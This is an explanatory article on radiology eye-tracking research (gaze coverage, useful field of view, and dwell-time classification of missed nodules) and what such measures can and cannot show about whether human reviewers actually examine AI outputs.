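# Eye-tracking as a test of whether human reviewers examine AI outputs: what radiology's gaze measures show and where they fail

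## What does an eye tracker record, and what would count as examining an AI's output?

Eye tracking measures where a person looks and for how long. Psychologists have recorded eye movements for more than a century. For about fifty years, radiology researchers have tracked doctors' eyes as they read X-rays and scans, largely to find out why trained people miss things that are visible in the image. The method is now also relevant to AI, because hospitals, companies and public bodies ask people to check what AI systems produce, and a person's approval is very little evidence that they checked.

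When an AI system drafts a report on a scan, a reviewer is supposed to check the draft before anyone uses it. The reviewer presses "approve", and the software stores a name, a time and a decision. This entry is much the same whether the reviewer carefully compared the draft with the scan or only glanced at the first line. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while its substance weakens. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how this can happen when the work exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Reviewers keep approving at the old rate, some of them in batches with little or no examination, and from outside nothing seems to have changed. According to *LAAF* (2026), review can also become ceremonial sign-off when the AI's output is fluent enough.

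*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires oversight of high-risk systems. Under this definition, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do so in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person identifies an inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, people correct the wrong outputs and keep the right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either would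 alone.

Reviewers who approve or reject an AI's output are trying to detect errors, which makes it hard in practice to define examination by its results. If the system is good, most of its outputs are correct, so a careful reviewer and a careless one usually reach the same decision. Their decisions differ only when an output is wrong, which may be rare, and the error may be discovered late or never. Checking in the meantime whether reviewers are examining outputs requires evidence about the reviewing itself.

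The framework suggests that this evidence would have to cover three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. One example from Gaube and colleagues is a tool that analyses CT scans of the head (X-ray images of successive slices) for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. If the workstation displayed only the probability, the radiologist would lack the information needed to check it. A radiologist who had the slices but never looked at the one with the bleed would fail to detect it. One who looked straight at a thin bright rim of blood but took it for bone would misinterpret it. A correct reading helps the patient only if the radiologist also has the authority, skill and means to override the tool. Gaze data provide the most evidence about detection, some about interpretation,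 and none about authority.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a reviewer examined an output can mean that their eyes landed on the relevant item, that they took it in, or that they would have caught an error there. An eye tracker measures only where the eyes landed. Taking the item in is a matter of perception and thought. Whether the reviewer would have caught an error is a hypothetical question that has an answer even when the output contained none.

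Looking at something, taking it in, and recognizing that it is wrong are different, as happens when someone proofreads an emailed invitation. The text contains the word "the" twice in a row and announces a meeting on Thursday the 12th, when the 12th is a Friday. The writer looks at both copies of "the" and at the date, but doesn't notice the repeated word. The writer takes in the date and could repeat it if asked, but has no calendar at hand and sees nothing wrong with it. The email goes out with both errors, even though a recording of the writer's gaze would look like careful proofreading.

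*Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) begins with cases such as missing a repeated word in a proofread email, car keys on a cluttered desk, or a motorcycle at an intersection. It separates failures that observers would probably all describe as "I didn't see it". The person's eyes may have stopped too far from the object to resolve it. The person may have seen it in some sense without noticing it, or noticed it and forgotten it before it mattered. The distinction matters in practice because more conspicuous clothing for motorcyclists does not help a driver who saw the motorcycle and forgot it.

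*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps on a user's behalf. It distinguishes perceived oversight (how attentive people believe they are), behavioural oversight (what they can be observed to do) and effective oversight. It defines effective oversight more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues do, as recognising when closer evaluation is needed and re-engaging at the right moment. A user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while attending only superficially to the content, or can read closely for a minute without touching anything. Gaze data is richer than a log of clicks, but both are evidence of behaviour.

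Gaze data also give stronger evidence that a visual examination did not happen than that it did. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026) write in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6* that a tracker can determine where an observer looked, "but not what they actually saw". However, if the gaze never came close enough to a logo on an advertisement for the person to make it out, the person did not notice it. Someone who did not look at an output may still have checked it, since a programmer can catch a faulty function by running a test on it without reading a line.

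### How a camera-based tracker works

Most eye trackers today are video cameras pointed at one or both eyes. A small lamp shines invisible infrared light on the eye. As *RELAY* explains, the software looks for two features in each video frame. One is the pupil, which appears dark in the usual setup because the eye absorbs most of the light that enters it. The other is the corneal reflection, a bright spot where the lamp's light bounces off the transparent front of the eye. When the eye rotates, the centre of the pupil shifts relative to that spot, and the software measures the offset between them.

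An offset in a camera image is not yet a place on a screen. To convert one into the other the operator calibrates the tracker: the person looks at a series of targets, typically between one and thirteen, whose positions the software knows. *Eye tracker calibration* mentions two kinds of conversion, a model of the eye's physical shape and a set of equations such as a second-order approximation. If *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical offsets, a full second-order equation for the horizontal screen position is

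*x* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*u* + *a*₂*v* + *a*₃*uv* + *a*₄*u*² + *a*₅*v*²

with another equation of the same form for the vertical position. Each equation has six unknown coefficients and each target supplies one data point for it, so this version needs at least six targets. Every user needs a separate calibration, because eyes differ in shape and size and because the direction in which the pupil points is not exactly the direction in which the person is looking.

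Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* that nobody knows the true gaze position, so researchers estimate a tracker's accuracy by asking people to look at a target, trusting that they do, and measuring how far away the reported position falls. Most commercial screen-based trackers have an error of around 0.5 degrees of visual angle, which is about half a centimetre on a screen 57 cm away, or roughly the spacing between lines of ordinary print. The error can grow during a session. For example, a change in pupil size may make the gaze appear to shift by several degrees when the eye has not turned, so the lighting during calibration should match the lighting during the task.

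The sampling rate is the number of gaze positions the tracker records each second, which ranges from 30 to about 2,000 in current devices. At 30 per second (30 Hz), the tracker records one position every 33 milliseconds. This is enough to tell which object a person looked at, since the eyes normally rest on a spot for more than 100 milliseconds, long enough for three samples. Studies of how fast the eye moves need 200 to 300 Hz or more.

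Some trackers hold the head still with a chin rest, some sit below a monitor and let the head move within a limited space, and some are worn as glasses. The more freely a person can move, the worse the data tends to be. Glasses report gaze relative to the head, so the analyst must work out afterwards what object lay in that direction. A radiologist moves through a CT scan slice by slice, so the same point on the screen shows different tissue from one moment to the next, and the recording is useful only if it also includes the slice on display. A recording of someone scrolling through a document must likewise include which part was on the screen.

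### From gaze positions to measures

Gaze position matters because vision is sharp only in a small area around it. Cones, the light-sensitive cells used for detailed daylight vision, are packed most densely at the centre of the retina and thin out away from it. Terms and figures for this central region vary somewhat. *AII amacrine cells in the primate fovea contribute to photopic vision* gives about 1.3 degrees for the foveola, the zone of densest packing, and about 5.5 degrees for the whole anatomical fovea, whereas *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* uses "fovea" for the central 2 degrees. The usual rule of thumb is that the sharp area is about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. On a page 57 cm away, it is between one and two centimetres across, enough for a word or two.

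A picture 40 cm square has about 500 times the area of a circle 2 cm across, so a person moving the centre of vision to three places a second would need nearly three minutes to cover it all, even if no two circles overlapped. Readers (radiologists and other clinicians who interpret medical images) rely on coarser vision for much of the picture. Any estimate of how much they searched therefore depends on the assumed useful field of view, the area around the point of gaze within which they can detect a given target.

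Crowding, as well as blur, limits vision outside the centre of gaze. Objects there become hard to recognise when others are close to them. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, accepts as a rule of thumb that neighbours interfere when they lie closer to an object than about half its distance from the point of gaze. If a letter is 4 degrees from that point, any other letter within about 2 degrees of it can make it hard to recognise, largely regardless of the letter's size. A spot on an empty background is therefore visible much further from the point of gaze than the same spot among ribs and blood vessels.

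People make up for their small area of sharp vision by moving their eyes. A fixation is a pause on one spot, on average 200 to 300 milliseconds long, during which the person takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump to the next spot. People make about three saccades a second, each lasting about 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the brain largely suppresses vision during them. The tracker records only a series of gaze positions, which software sorts into fixations and saccades by applying a rule. *Data-Driven Insights into E-Learning* gives a typical rule, which counts the gaze as a fixation if it stays within about 1 degree for at least 100 milliseconds. A different threshold yields a different number of fixations from the same recording, so counts from two studies are comparable only if both used similar rules.

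The analyst connects fixations with content by drawing a region of interest, such as a tumour plus a margin, and counting the gaze that falls inside it. Dwell time is the total time the gaze spends in the region across all visits. A 60 Hz tracker takes 60 samples a second, so 45 samples inside the region amount to 0.75 seconds. Time to first fixation is the interval between the appearance of the image and the first fixation in the region, and it has no value if no fixation lands there. Both measures depend on where the analyst draws the region's boundary. Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin no smaller than the tracker's own error, so a spot 5 mm wide, viewed from 57 cm with an error of half a degree, needs a region at least 1.5 cm across. The dwell time for that region will include some gaze that rested beside the spot.

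None of these quantities measures attention. Researchers commonly treat where a person looks as where they are attending, but *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* gives this as an example of an assumption that the field still debates.

### Why radiology has the most developed measures

Medical images suit this kind of measurement unusually well. An X-ray has edges, so researchers can measure what share of it a reader searched. The reader usually has a known target, such as a nodule, a small rounded spot in the lung that may be an early cancer. Later evidence can also show whether the reader was right. A biopsy may confirm the disease, or a tumour may grow and researchers may find that it was already visible on the earlier image. Once they know its location, they can check whether the reader's eyes ever went to it. Few other kinds of checking offer all of this. A reviewer of an AI-written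 legal summary, for example, does not know what sort of error to look for and may never learn that there was one.

Radiology also had strong reasons to track readers' eyes. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, note that many cancers are missed although they may be visible in the image, and that failure to report a significant finding is a major source of malpractice suits. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, treat missing a tumour on a chest X-ray and missing a typo in a CV as the same general kind of error, though only the missed tumour is likely to lead to a lawsuit. Wu and Wolfe also report that people are surprisingly bad at knowing which parts of an image they have looked at, so asking readers where they looked is a poor substitute for eye tracking.

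Many readers now work with software such as computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious places on a medical image for them to consider. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist who uses and corrects such a tool is both its user and its overseer. For this radiologist, examining the output means comparing the marks with the tissue underneath and also looking at tissue the software left unmarked.

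Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a CAD system or a reader performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Suppose 1,000 people attend a screening and 10 of them have cancer. A system with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 9 of the 10 cancers and clears 891 of the 990 healthy people. It also flags the other 99 healthy people, so only one flag in twelve points to a cancer. A reader who dismissed eleven of every twelve flags could be doing excellent work or no work at all, and the dismissal rate alone would not show which. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the same point about oversight in general, that a high rate of corrections does not by itself show that the oversight is good.

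Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. In the screening example, it could lead a reader to accept some of the 99 false flags and call healthy people back for tests. It could also lead a reader to miss the tenth cancer, which the software did not mark. A reader who assumes that unmarked areas are clear may never look at the cancer's location, or may look only briefly.

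## How is visual coverage calculated, and why do the figures differ so much?

Coverage, the usual measure of how much of a scan a reader searched, is the share of an image, organ or document that fell within the reader's assumed useful field of view. It includes areas that CAD left unmarked. Published averages for radiologists searching lung CT scans range from about 27 to 69 percent, partly because radiologists search differently and partly because researchers calculate coverage differently.

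### The calculation

The analyst first outlines the organ. On a chest X-ray, this removes the neck, the shoulders and the empty margins, so that a reader who ignores them loses nothing. The analyst then places a disc the size of the assumed useful field of view at each gaze point, merges the discs so that no spot counts twice, and discards whatever falls outside the outline. The merged area is the union of the discs, and coverage is

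coverage = (area of the organ inside at least one disc) ÷ (total area of the organ)

A tenth look at the same spot adds nothing.

For CT, the calculation also requires a record of which slice was on the screen at each moment. Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, describe a simple method. They recorded the gaze of 25 students with no medical training who searched 51-slice chest scans for nodules. Software made a black-and-white copy of every slice, with lung tissue in white. It then painted a black disc 2.5 degrees in diameter on each slice's copy wherever the student's gaze had rested while viewing that slice. Coverage was the share of white pixels that had been painted black. If a scan began with 10 million white pixels and ended with 6 million, the student had covered 40 percent.

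A disc on slice 20 covers nothing on slice 21, so coverage depends on scrolling as much as on eye movement. Wu and Wolfe describe "drillers", who keep their gaze in one area and scroll quickly through the depth of the lung, and "scanners", who look widely across each slice and scroll slowly. A driller who holds still through 30 slices covers 30 discs, the same as a scanner who looks at 30 well-separated places on a single slice. The scanner needs about ten seconds to do this, while the driller may need only two or three.

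The driller may scroll through slices too quickly to spot nodules. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, showed chest images to three experienced viewers for between 60 and 480 milliseconds, with the viewer's gaze already aimed at the spot in question. Detection of nodules improved as the exposure lengthened to 180 milliseconds, then levelled off. A slice shown for 50 milliseconds still adds a full disc to the coverage total, even though a reader could easily miss a nodule at the disc's centre. The 180-millisecond figure may not apply to CT, because nodules pop in and out of view as the reader scrolls, which is a cue that still images lack. An analyst who requires a minimum viewing time for each slice will get a lower coverage figure from the same recording.

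Another method divides the image into a grid, joins successive fixations with straight lines and counts the cells that the lines cross. This method still relies on an assumption about the useful field of view, because the choice of cell size affects the result just as the choice of disc size does. The count also includes cells that the eye only jumped over. Two fixations ten cells apart in the same row give a count of 11, although the gaze paused in only two of those cells. A grid count describes reasonably well how widely the gaze travelled, but it is a poor estimate of how much the reader could have seen.

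### The same eye movements, 27 percent or 86 percent

The size of the disc has a very large effect on calculated coverage, as an invented example shows. A square image is 20 degrees on each side, about the width of the chest X-rays displayed in Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, so its area *A* is 400 square degrees. A reader makes 40 fixations at random points on the image, which takes about 13 seconds.

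A disc of radius *r* covers a given spot if its centre lands within *r* of that spot, which has a probability of about π*r*²/*A*. The spot escapes all *n* discs with probability (1 − π*r*²/*A*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*n*π*r*²/*A*) when each disc is small compared with the image. The expected coverage is therefore

coverage ≈ 1 − exp(−*n*π*r*²/*A*)

With a radius of 1 degree, *n*π*r*²/*A* is 0.31 and coverage is 27 percent. With a radius of 2.5 degrees it is 1.96, and coverage is 86 percent. The eye movements are identical. (Both figures are slightly too high, because the formula ignores the parts of discs that hang over the edge of the image.)

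Large discs also hide differences between readers. With a radius of 5 degrees, the 40 fixations cover more than 99.9 percent of the image, and 20 would cover 98 percent.

Readers' fixations are not random. Readers return to places that interest them, which lowers coverage, and avoid wasted fixations, which raises it. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) describes a comparison between people searching chest X-rays and a computer scanning them at random. Coverage was similar for the first ten seconds, after which the people covered more. The formula is therefore fairly accurate for short searches but less so for long ones.

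Wu and Wolfe advise caution about absolute coverage figures but find relative statements more convincing. If the useful field of view is the same under two conditions, they consider it reasonable to say that readers looked at more of the image under one than under the other. This is usually right, but the ranking can depend on the radius of the disc counted as seen around each fixation. Suppose that on the same 20-degree image Anna makes 10 fixations at least 5 degrees apart, and Ben makes 20 in a compact block, 2 degrees apart. With a radius of 1 degree, Anna covers 8 percent and Ben 16 percent. With a radius of 2.5 degrees, Ben's discs overlap heavily and Anna's do not, so Anna covers 49 percent and Ben 34 percent. In practice, the choice of field changed the result of a 2012 CAD experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues.

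### How large is the useful field of view?

How much a person can take in during one fixation depends on the task. Wu and Wolfe use the example of a clock face with one number out of sequence. With the gaze fixed on the centre, a person can read each number in turn, but one fixation of a quarter to a third of a second may be too short to find the wrong one. The numbers are large enough to read, so the limit is attention. Easier targets can be detected over a much wider area. The psychologist Andries Sanders found that observers barely moved their eyes to detect targets within 30 degrees.

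For lung nodules, most researchers have used 5 degrees. They usually trace this figure to Harold Kundel, a radiologist who pioneered this kind of eye tracking, and in particular to a 1987 study in which he and his colleagues compared human search with random and systematic scanning. Among later authors, Van De Luecht and Reed call 5 degrees the radius of the field on chest X-rays, but Drew, Võ and colleagues treated it as the diameter in *Scanners and drillers* (2013). A field with a 5-degree radius has four times the area of one with a 5-degree diameter.

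The older papers support the convention of treating 5 degrees as a diameter. Krupinski and colleagues, who included Kundel, drew circles 5 degrees in diameter around the regions they wanted viewers to examine. Williams and Drew, citing Kundel's group, also give 5 degrees as the diameter in earlier research on flat images. Wu and Wolfe describe a separate experiment that used 5 degrees as a distance. Carmody and colleagues flashed chest X-rays for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, and detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of gaze. This shows how detection fades with distance, but it does not establish 5 degrees as the radius within which a reader can be relied on to see a nodule.

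The 5-degree diameter isn't settled either. Wu and Wolfe cite a study of low-contrast nodules by Kundel and colleagues in which the most effective field had a radius of 3.5 degrees, or a diameter of 7 degrees. Carmody and colleagues give a "3-deg useful field of view" for research that Kundel's group published in 1978, but don't specify whether this is a radius or a diameter. In the example of 40 random fixations, coverage is 51 percent with a field 3 degrees across, 86 percent with 5 degrees, and 98 percent with 7 degrees.

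Ebner, Tall and colleagues (2017), in *Variations in the functional visual field for detection of lung nodules*, tested how the field changes with the nodule and its surroundings. They took 5 cm thick blocks of lung from three CT scans and placed an artificial mass in the centre of each. In 192 of the 207 blocks they added a second nodule, either 3–4 mm or 5–8 mm in diameter, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 mm away in one of eight directions. Six radiologists watched each block once as a video at three slices a second. An eye tracker ensured that they kept their gaze on the central mass, so they could detect the second nodule only with peripheral vision. The radiologists rated their confidence that the second nodule was present and indicated where it was.

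The nodule's diameter had the strongest association with detection, followed by its distance from the mass. Both mattered for all six radiologists. The complexity of the surrounding lung ranked third and mattered for five of the six. Ebner and colleagues measured it by counting the separate bright structures nearby, such as vessels in cross-section. The radiologists also differed substantially in how much each factor affected them.

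If this is right, the coverage calculated from a recording should depend on the target and its surroundings. A reader may have searched most of a lung for 8 mm nodules but much less of it for 3 mm nodules, and less still where blood vessels are dense. A fixed disc does not adjust for these differences or for differences between readers. In a later review, *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, Williams and Drew (2019) warn that 5 degrees may be too generous for CT. Wu and Wolfe conclude that calculating the percentage of an image a reader examined would require measuring the field for that specific task.

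### Why one study found 69 percent and another 27

Drew and colleagues (2013) gave 24 radiologists up to three minutes to search each of five lung scans. They counted the area within a disc 5 degrees in diameter around each gaze point as covered. By this measure, the radiologists covered an average of 69 percent of the lung, ranging from 44 to 92 percent. In *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules*, Rubin (2015) tracked 13 radiologists on 40 scans containing an average of 3.9 artificial nodules, each 5 mm in diameter. The radiologists took an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan and covered only 26.7 percent of the lung.

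Rubin measured coverage as gaze volume, meaning all lung tissue within 50 pixels, or about 3 cm, of any gaze point. Of the 992 nodules that the radiologists correctly detected, 990 lay within 50 pixels of the nearest gaze point, but this does not show how large the useful field of view was. A reader who notices something at the edge of vision will usually look straight at it before reporting it, so by the end of the search the gaze will have been close to nearly every reported nodule, however far away it was when the reader first noticed it.

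The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* attributes the gap between Drew's 69 percent and Rubin's 26.7 percent to their different definitions of the field. At first sight, the arithmetic is consistent with this. Williams and Drew, in their review, convert Rubin's 50 pixels to a window of 2.6 degrees. If the disc was 2.6 degrees across, it had about a quarter of the area of Drew's. Starting from 69 percent, the formula for random fixations gives 27 percent for a disc of that size, almost exactly Rubin's figure.

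However, this works only if 2.6 degrees is a diameter. Rubin's definition suggests it is a radius, because tissue within 50 pixels of a gaze point lies inside a disc with a 50-pixel radius. Van De Luecht and Reed also read it this way, describing the searched volume as the lung within 2 to 2.5 degrees of the gaze. If 50 pixels equal 2.6 degrees, the full disc was 5.2 degrees across, slightly larger than Drew's, and the formula predicts coverage of 72 percent instead of 27. On this reading, which seems the better one, field size explains none of the gap.

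The number of slices may explain part of the gap. In 3 minutes and 16 seconds, a reader can give each slice of a 100-slice scan about two seconds, but each slice of a 400-slice scan only about half a second. Finer slicing can therefore lower coverage even if the lung and the reader's effort stay the same. The studies also used different eye trackers, and an analysis that includes every gaze sample will usually give a higher figure than one that includes only fixations. Separating these causes would require running both sets of recordings through the same calculation. The range within Drew's study is easier to interpret because all 24 radiologists faced the same time limit and the same disc, so the difference between 44 and 92 percent mostly reflects how they searched.

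Ellis and colleagues (2006) reported coverage below 50 percent with a field of 2 degrees, but again it matters whether this is a radius or a diameter. By the formula for random fixations, Drew's 69 percent would become about 53 percent with a 2-degree radius and 17 percent with a 2-degree diameter. Ellis's readers could therefore have searched less than Drew's radiologists if 2 degrees was the radius, or considerably more if it was the diameter. The scans may also have differed, since Stephen Ellis's earlier thesis, *An analysis of radiologists' assimilation of computed tomographic examinations of the lungs*, concerned high-resolution CT, which doctors mainly use to assess widespread lung disease. A reader can often judge such disease from a sample of the tissue, whereas a nodule may be visible on only a few slices.

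Coverage was 40 to 42 percent for the students in Williams and Drew's experiment, compared with 69 percent for Drew's radiologists. The students had no time limit and took about three minutes per scan. Their coverage was calculated with a disc only 2.5 degrees across, which the experimenters chose partly because novices may take in less at each fixation. With a 5-degree disc, the formula would put the students at about 87 percent, well above the average radiologist.

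| Study | Who searched | Time per scan | Assumed field | Lung covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues (2013) | 24 radiologists, 5 scans | up to 3 min | 5° diameter | 69% |
| Rubin (2015) | 13 radiologists, 40 scans | 3 min 16 s on average | 50-pixel radius | 26.7% |
| Williams and Drew (2017) | 25 untrained students, 20 scans | no limit; about 3 min | 2.5° diameter | 40–42% |

### Errors in the recording

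Even when the disc size is agreed, coverage depends on the accuracy of the gaze data. The system Carmody and colleagues used in 1981 was accurate to 1 degree, about twice the typical error of a modern tracker. A steady error shifts every disc in the same direction. This hardly changes total coverage, except where discs move across the edge of the lung, but it changes which tissue counts as covered. With a 1-degree error, a disc 5 degrees across covers only three-quarters of the area it should, and a disc 2.5 degrees across covers half. A coverage figure of 60 percent may therefore be nearly right even if the map is wrong about whether a particular nodule was covered.

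The error can also grow during a session, which researchers call drift. Carmody and colleagues guarded against drift by calibrating before and after every trial, which lasted at most ten seconds. They kept only recordings that met the 1-degree standard, which left 136 of the 144 trials with a nodule. Drift is harder to control with CT because each scan takes minutes to search. Williams and Drew recalibrated after every five to seven scans, or roughly every 16 to 22 minutes of searching, although they used a chin rest to keep the head still. They also lost one participant's gaze data because calibration failed.

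Random noise, unlike drift, raises coverage, so a noisier tracker can make a reader look more thorough. Suppose a reader looks steadily at one spot and the recorded samples scatter by up to half a degree in every direction. If the analyst paints a disc 2.5 degrees across at each sample, the painted patch grows to 3.5 degrees across and nearly doubles in area.

Lost samples usually lower coverage. Trackers lose the eye when people blink, turn away or move out of range. If the tracker misses only part of a fixation, the remaining samples still mark the spot, but if it misses the whole fixation, the disc for that fixation is lost. Losing 8 of the 40 fixations in the invented example would cut coverage from 27 to 22 percent with the small disc and from 86 to 79 percent with the large one. From the coverage figure alone, no one could tell whether the reader skipped part of the lung or the tracker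 failed while the reader was looking at it.

The analyst must also decide whether to draw discs at every sample or only at fixations. Williams and Drew used every sample, at 500 a second. At that rate, a 10-degree jump lasting 40 milliseconds yields about 20 samples, and unless the analyst removes them, their discs form a continuous strip between the two fixations. With discs 2.5 degrees across, the strip and its ends cover about 30 square degrees, compared with 10 for the two fixations alone. The grid method has the same fault, because it also counts places the eye merely crossed as covered.

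Using only fixations avoids the strip, but the result then depends on how the software defines a fixation. In the studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, the thresholds ranged from 1 to 3 degrees of visual angle and from 100 to 200 milliseconds. The 200-millisecond threshold is close to the length of an average fixation, so it may discard many real ones. Fixations are harder to define on CT. When a reader holds the gaze still and scrolls, the software records one long fixation, even though the tissue under it changes with every slice. To count how often people returned to a place, Williams and Drew treated each of these fixations as a cylinder through all the slices shown during it. A reader may also follow a blood vessel as it drifts across the screen from slice to slice. This smooth eye movement is neither a fixation nor a saccade, so software that recognises only those two misclassifies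 it.

### What a coverage figure must state

A coverage percentage means little unless the study gives the size of the disc in degrees and says whether that is the radius or the diameter. If the size is in pixels or centimetres, readers of the study also need the viewing distance and the scale of the display. They need to know which area the percentage refers to, since a person who covers half the lungs may have covered only a quarter of the image. For CT, the number of slices, any minimum viewing time, the target and the time allowed also matter.

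Williams and Drew's result for uninterrupted searches, for example, should be reported with the task and the method of calculation. Untrained students searched 51-slice chest scans for nodules, without a time limit, and covered 40 percent of the lung pixels, counting a disc 2.5 degrees in diameter around every gaze sample on the slice displayed at that moment. A full account would also give the tracker's measured error during the session, the share of samples it lost, and the coverage calculated from the same recordings with two or three other disc sizes.

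## What can dwell time say about why something was missed?

A reader can miss a nodule in tissue that a coverage map counts as searched. In *Visual scanning, pattern recognition and decision-making in pulmonary nodule detection*, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) tracked radiologists' eyes during a search of chest X-rays and used the gaze data to sort the nodules that the radiologists failed to report into three groups. A miss is a search error if the nodule never came within the reader's useful field of view, a recognition error if it did but only briefly, and a decision error if the reader viewed it for longer.

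By this rule, 30 percent of the misses were search errors, 25 percent were recognition errors and 45 percent were decision errors. Wu and Wolfe explain the labels by saying that a brief look gives no sign that the reader noted anything of interest, while long or repeated looks suggest that the reader knew, explicitly or not, that the spot deserved attention but judged it wrongly. The distinction matters for training because a radiologist who makes search errors needs to look in more places, while one who makes decision errors needs to get better at telling nodules from ribs and blood vessels.

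The 1978 study had only two readers, according to Van De Luecht and Reed, but later work on chest X-rays supports its main finding, that radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. *Searching for lung nodules* (Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski, 1989) found that readers had looked for a long time at most missed nodules and at most false alarms, the healthy spots they reported as nodules. In *Detection or decision errors* (2004), Manning, Ethell and Donovan tracked the eyes of four experienced radiologists reading 45 X-rays that contained 33 nodules. The radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, so none of the misses was a search error. They looked at these nodules for an average of 3.1 seconds, about half the time they gave to the nodules they reported. With one second as the cutoff between a brief and a long look, 65 percent of the misses were decision errors.

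### The labels depend on the thresholds

Researchers have used different versions of the rule. The 1978 study counted gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule and separated recognition errors from decision errors at 600 milliseconds, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019). In *Scanners and drillers*, Drew, Võ and colleagues used 5 degrees and one second.

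Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader misses three nodules. The gaze came no closer than 3 degrees to nodule A, and stayed at that distance for 1.2 seconds. It rested 1 degree from nodule B for 0.7 seconds, and 2 degrees from nodule C for 1.3 seconds. With a field 5 degrees in diameter, which reaches 2.5 degrees from the point of gaze, and a cut-off of one second, each miss falls into a different one of the three types. A different field size or cut-off could change those labels.

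| Radius of field | Cut-off | Nodule A | Nodule B | Nodule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 1 s | search | recognition | decision |
| 3.5° | 1 s | decision | recognition | decision |
| 1.5° | 1 s | search | recognition | search |
| 2.5° | 0.6 s | search | decision | decision |
| 2.5° | 1.5 s | search | recognition | recognition |

Nodule C receives all three labels from the same eye movements. Widening the field changes nodule A directly from a search error to a decision error, because a long look that fell outside the smaller field now counts in full. The three field sizes and the two shorter cut-offs are all based on published work.

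The classification also depends on what the analyst times. Brunyé and colleagues describe the cut-off as a limit on single fixations, whereas Manning's group, in later work, added together repeated fixations within an area of up to 5 degrees. A single fixation rarely lasts a second, but four ordinary ones can add up to that. If a reader makes five fixations of 250 milliseconds on a nodule and doesn't report it, the miss is a recognition error by the first method and a decision error by the second.

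### What the one-second mark separates

*Time-dependent observer errors in pulmonary nodule detection* (Manning, Barker-Mill and colleagues, 2006) gives the most detailed figures on dwell time. The researchers tracked the gaze of eight radiologists, eight radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) and eight first-year students as they examined 120 chest X-rays containing 81 nodules. For each type of decision, they calculated the share with a dwell time longer than a given value.

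The radiologists spent more than a second looking at 80 percent of the nodules they reported, half of the nodules they missed, and about a fifth of the healthy places they looked at and rightly left unreported. On a chest X-ray, then, one second roughly separates the typical reported nodule from the typical correct dismissal.

Dwell time is a poor test of recognition, though. The radiologists must have recognised the nodules they reported, yet they looked at a fifth of them for less than a second. When Carmody and colleagues flashed X-rays for 480 milliseconds, with the viewer's gaze already on the right spot, viewers detected all of the most visible nodules. A reader could presumably recognise a suspicious spot and reject it just as quickly, and the rule would then label the miss a recognition error.

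Some of the long gaze on reported nodules may also have come after participants recognized them, because they had to indicate where each nodule was and rate their confidence in it. They did neither for the nodules they missed.

Training also changed the mix of errors. Before a six-month course in reading chest X-rays, the radiographers had looked for more than a second at a little over 60 percent of the nodules they missed. When five of the eight repeated the test after the course, the share was just over 40 percent. The median gaze on nodules they correctly reported also fell, from 3.3 to 2.5 seconds, so the radiographers may simply have become faster at everything. That explanation is simpler than the literal reading, in which the course replaced decision errors with recognition errors.

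Even results from the same research group vary. The 2004 and 2006 studies appear to have used the same bank of images. In the first, radiologists looked at missed nodules for 3.1 seconds on average. In the second, the median was 1 second and the longest was 4.75 seconds. The earlier study tracked half as many radiologists, and only on some of the images, so its 65 percent figure for decision errors is a rough estimate.

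### Deliberation, difficulty or a wandering mind

The term "decision error" implies that the reader considered the nodule and rejected it. The best evidence for this comes from the order of the eye movements. Carmody and colleagues tracked four radiologists during free search and looked for comparison scans, in which the gaze left a nodule, jumped at least 5 degrees to another part of the image, and later returned. They made comparison scans for 19 percent of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 83 percent of those they reported with low confidence, and 86 percent of those they looked at but did not report.

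This pattern suggests that the radiologist was comparing a doubtful spot with ribs and blood vessels. Inattention explains it less well, because a radiologist whose mind was wandering would have no particular reason to look away from the nodule and then back at it. On normal images, only 1.7 percent of saccades were part of such a pattern. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier percentage, which counts nodules rather than eye movements. But the radiologists made only 59 of these movements in 94 searches of normal images, fewer than one per search, so they rarely made one at any particular healthy spot.

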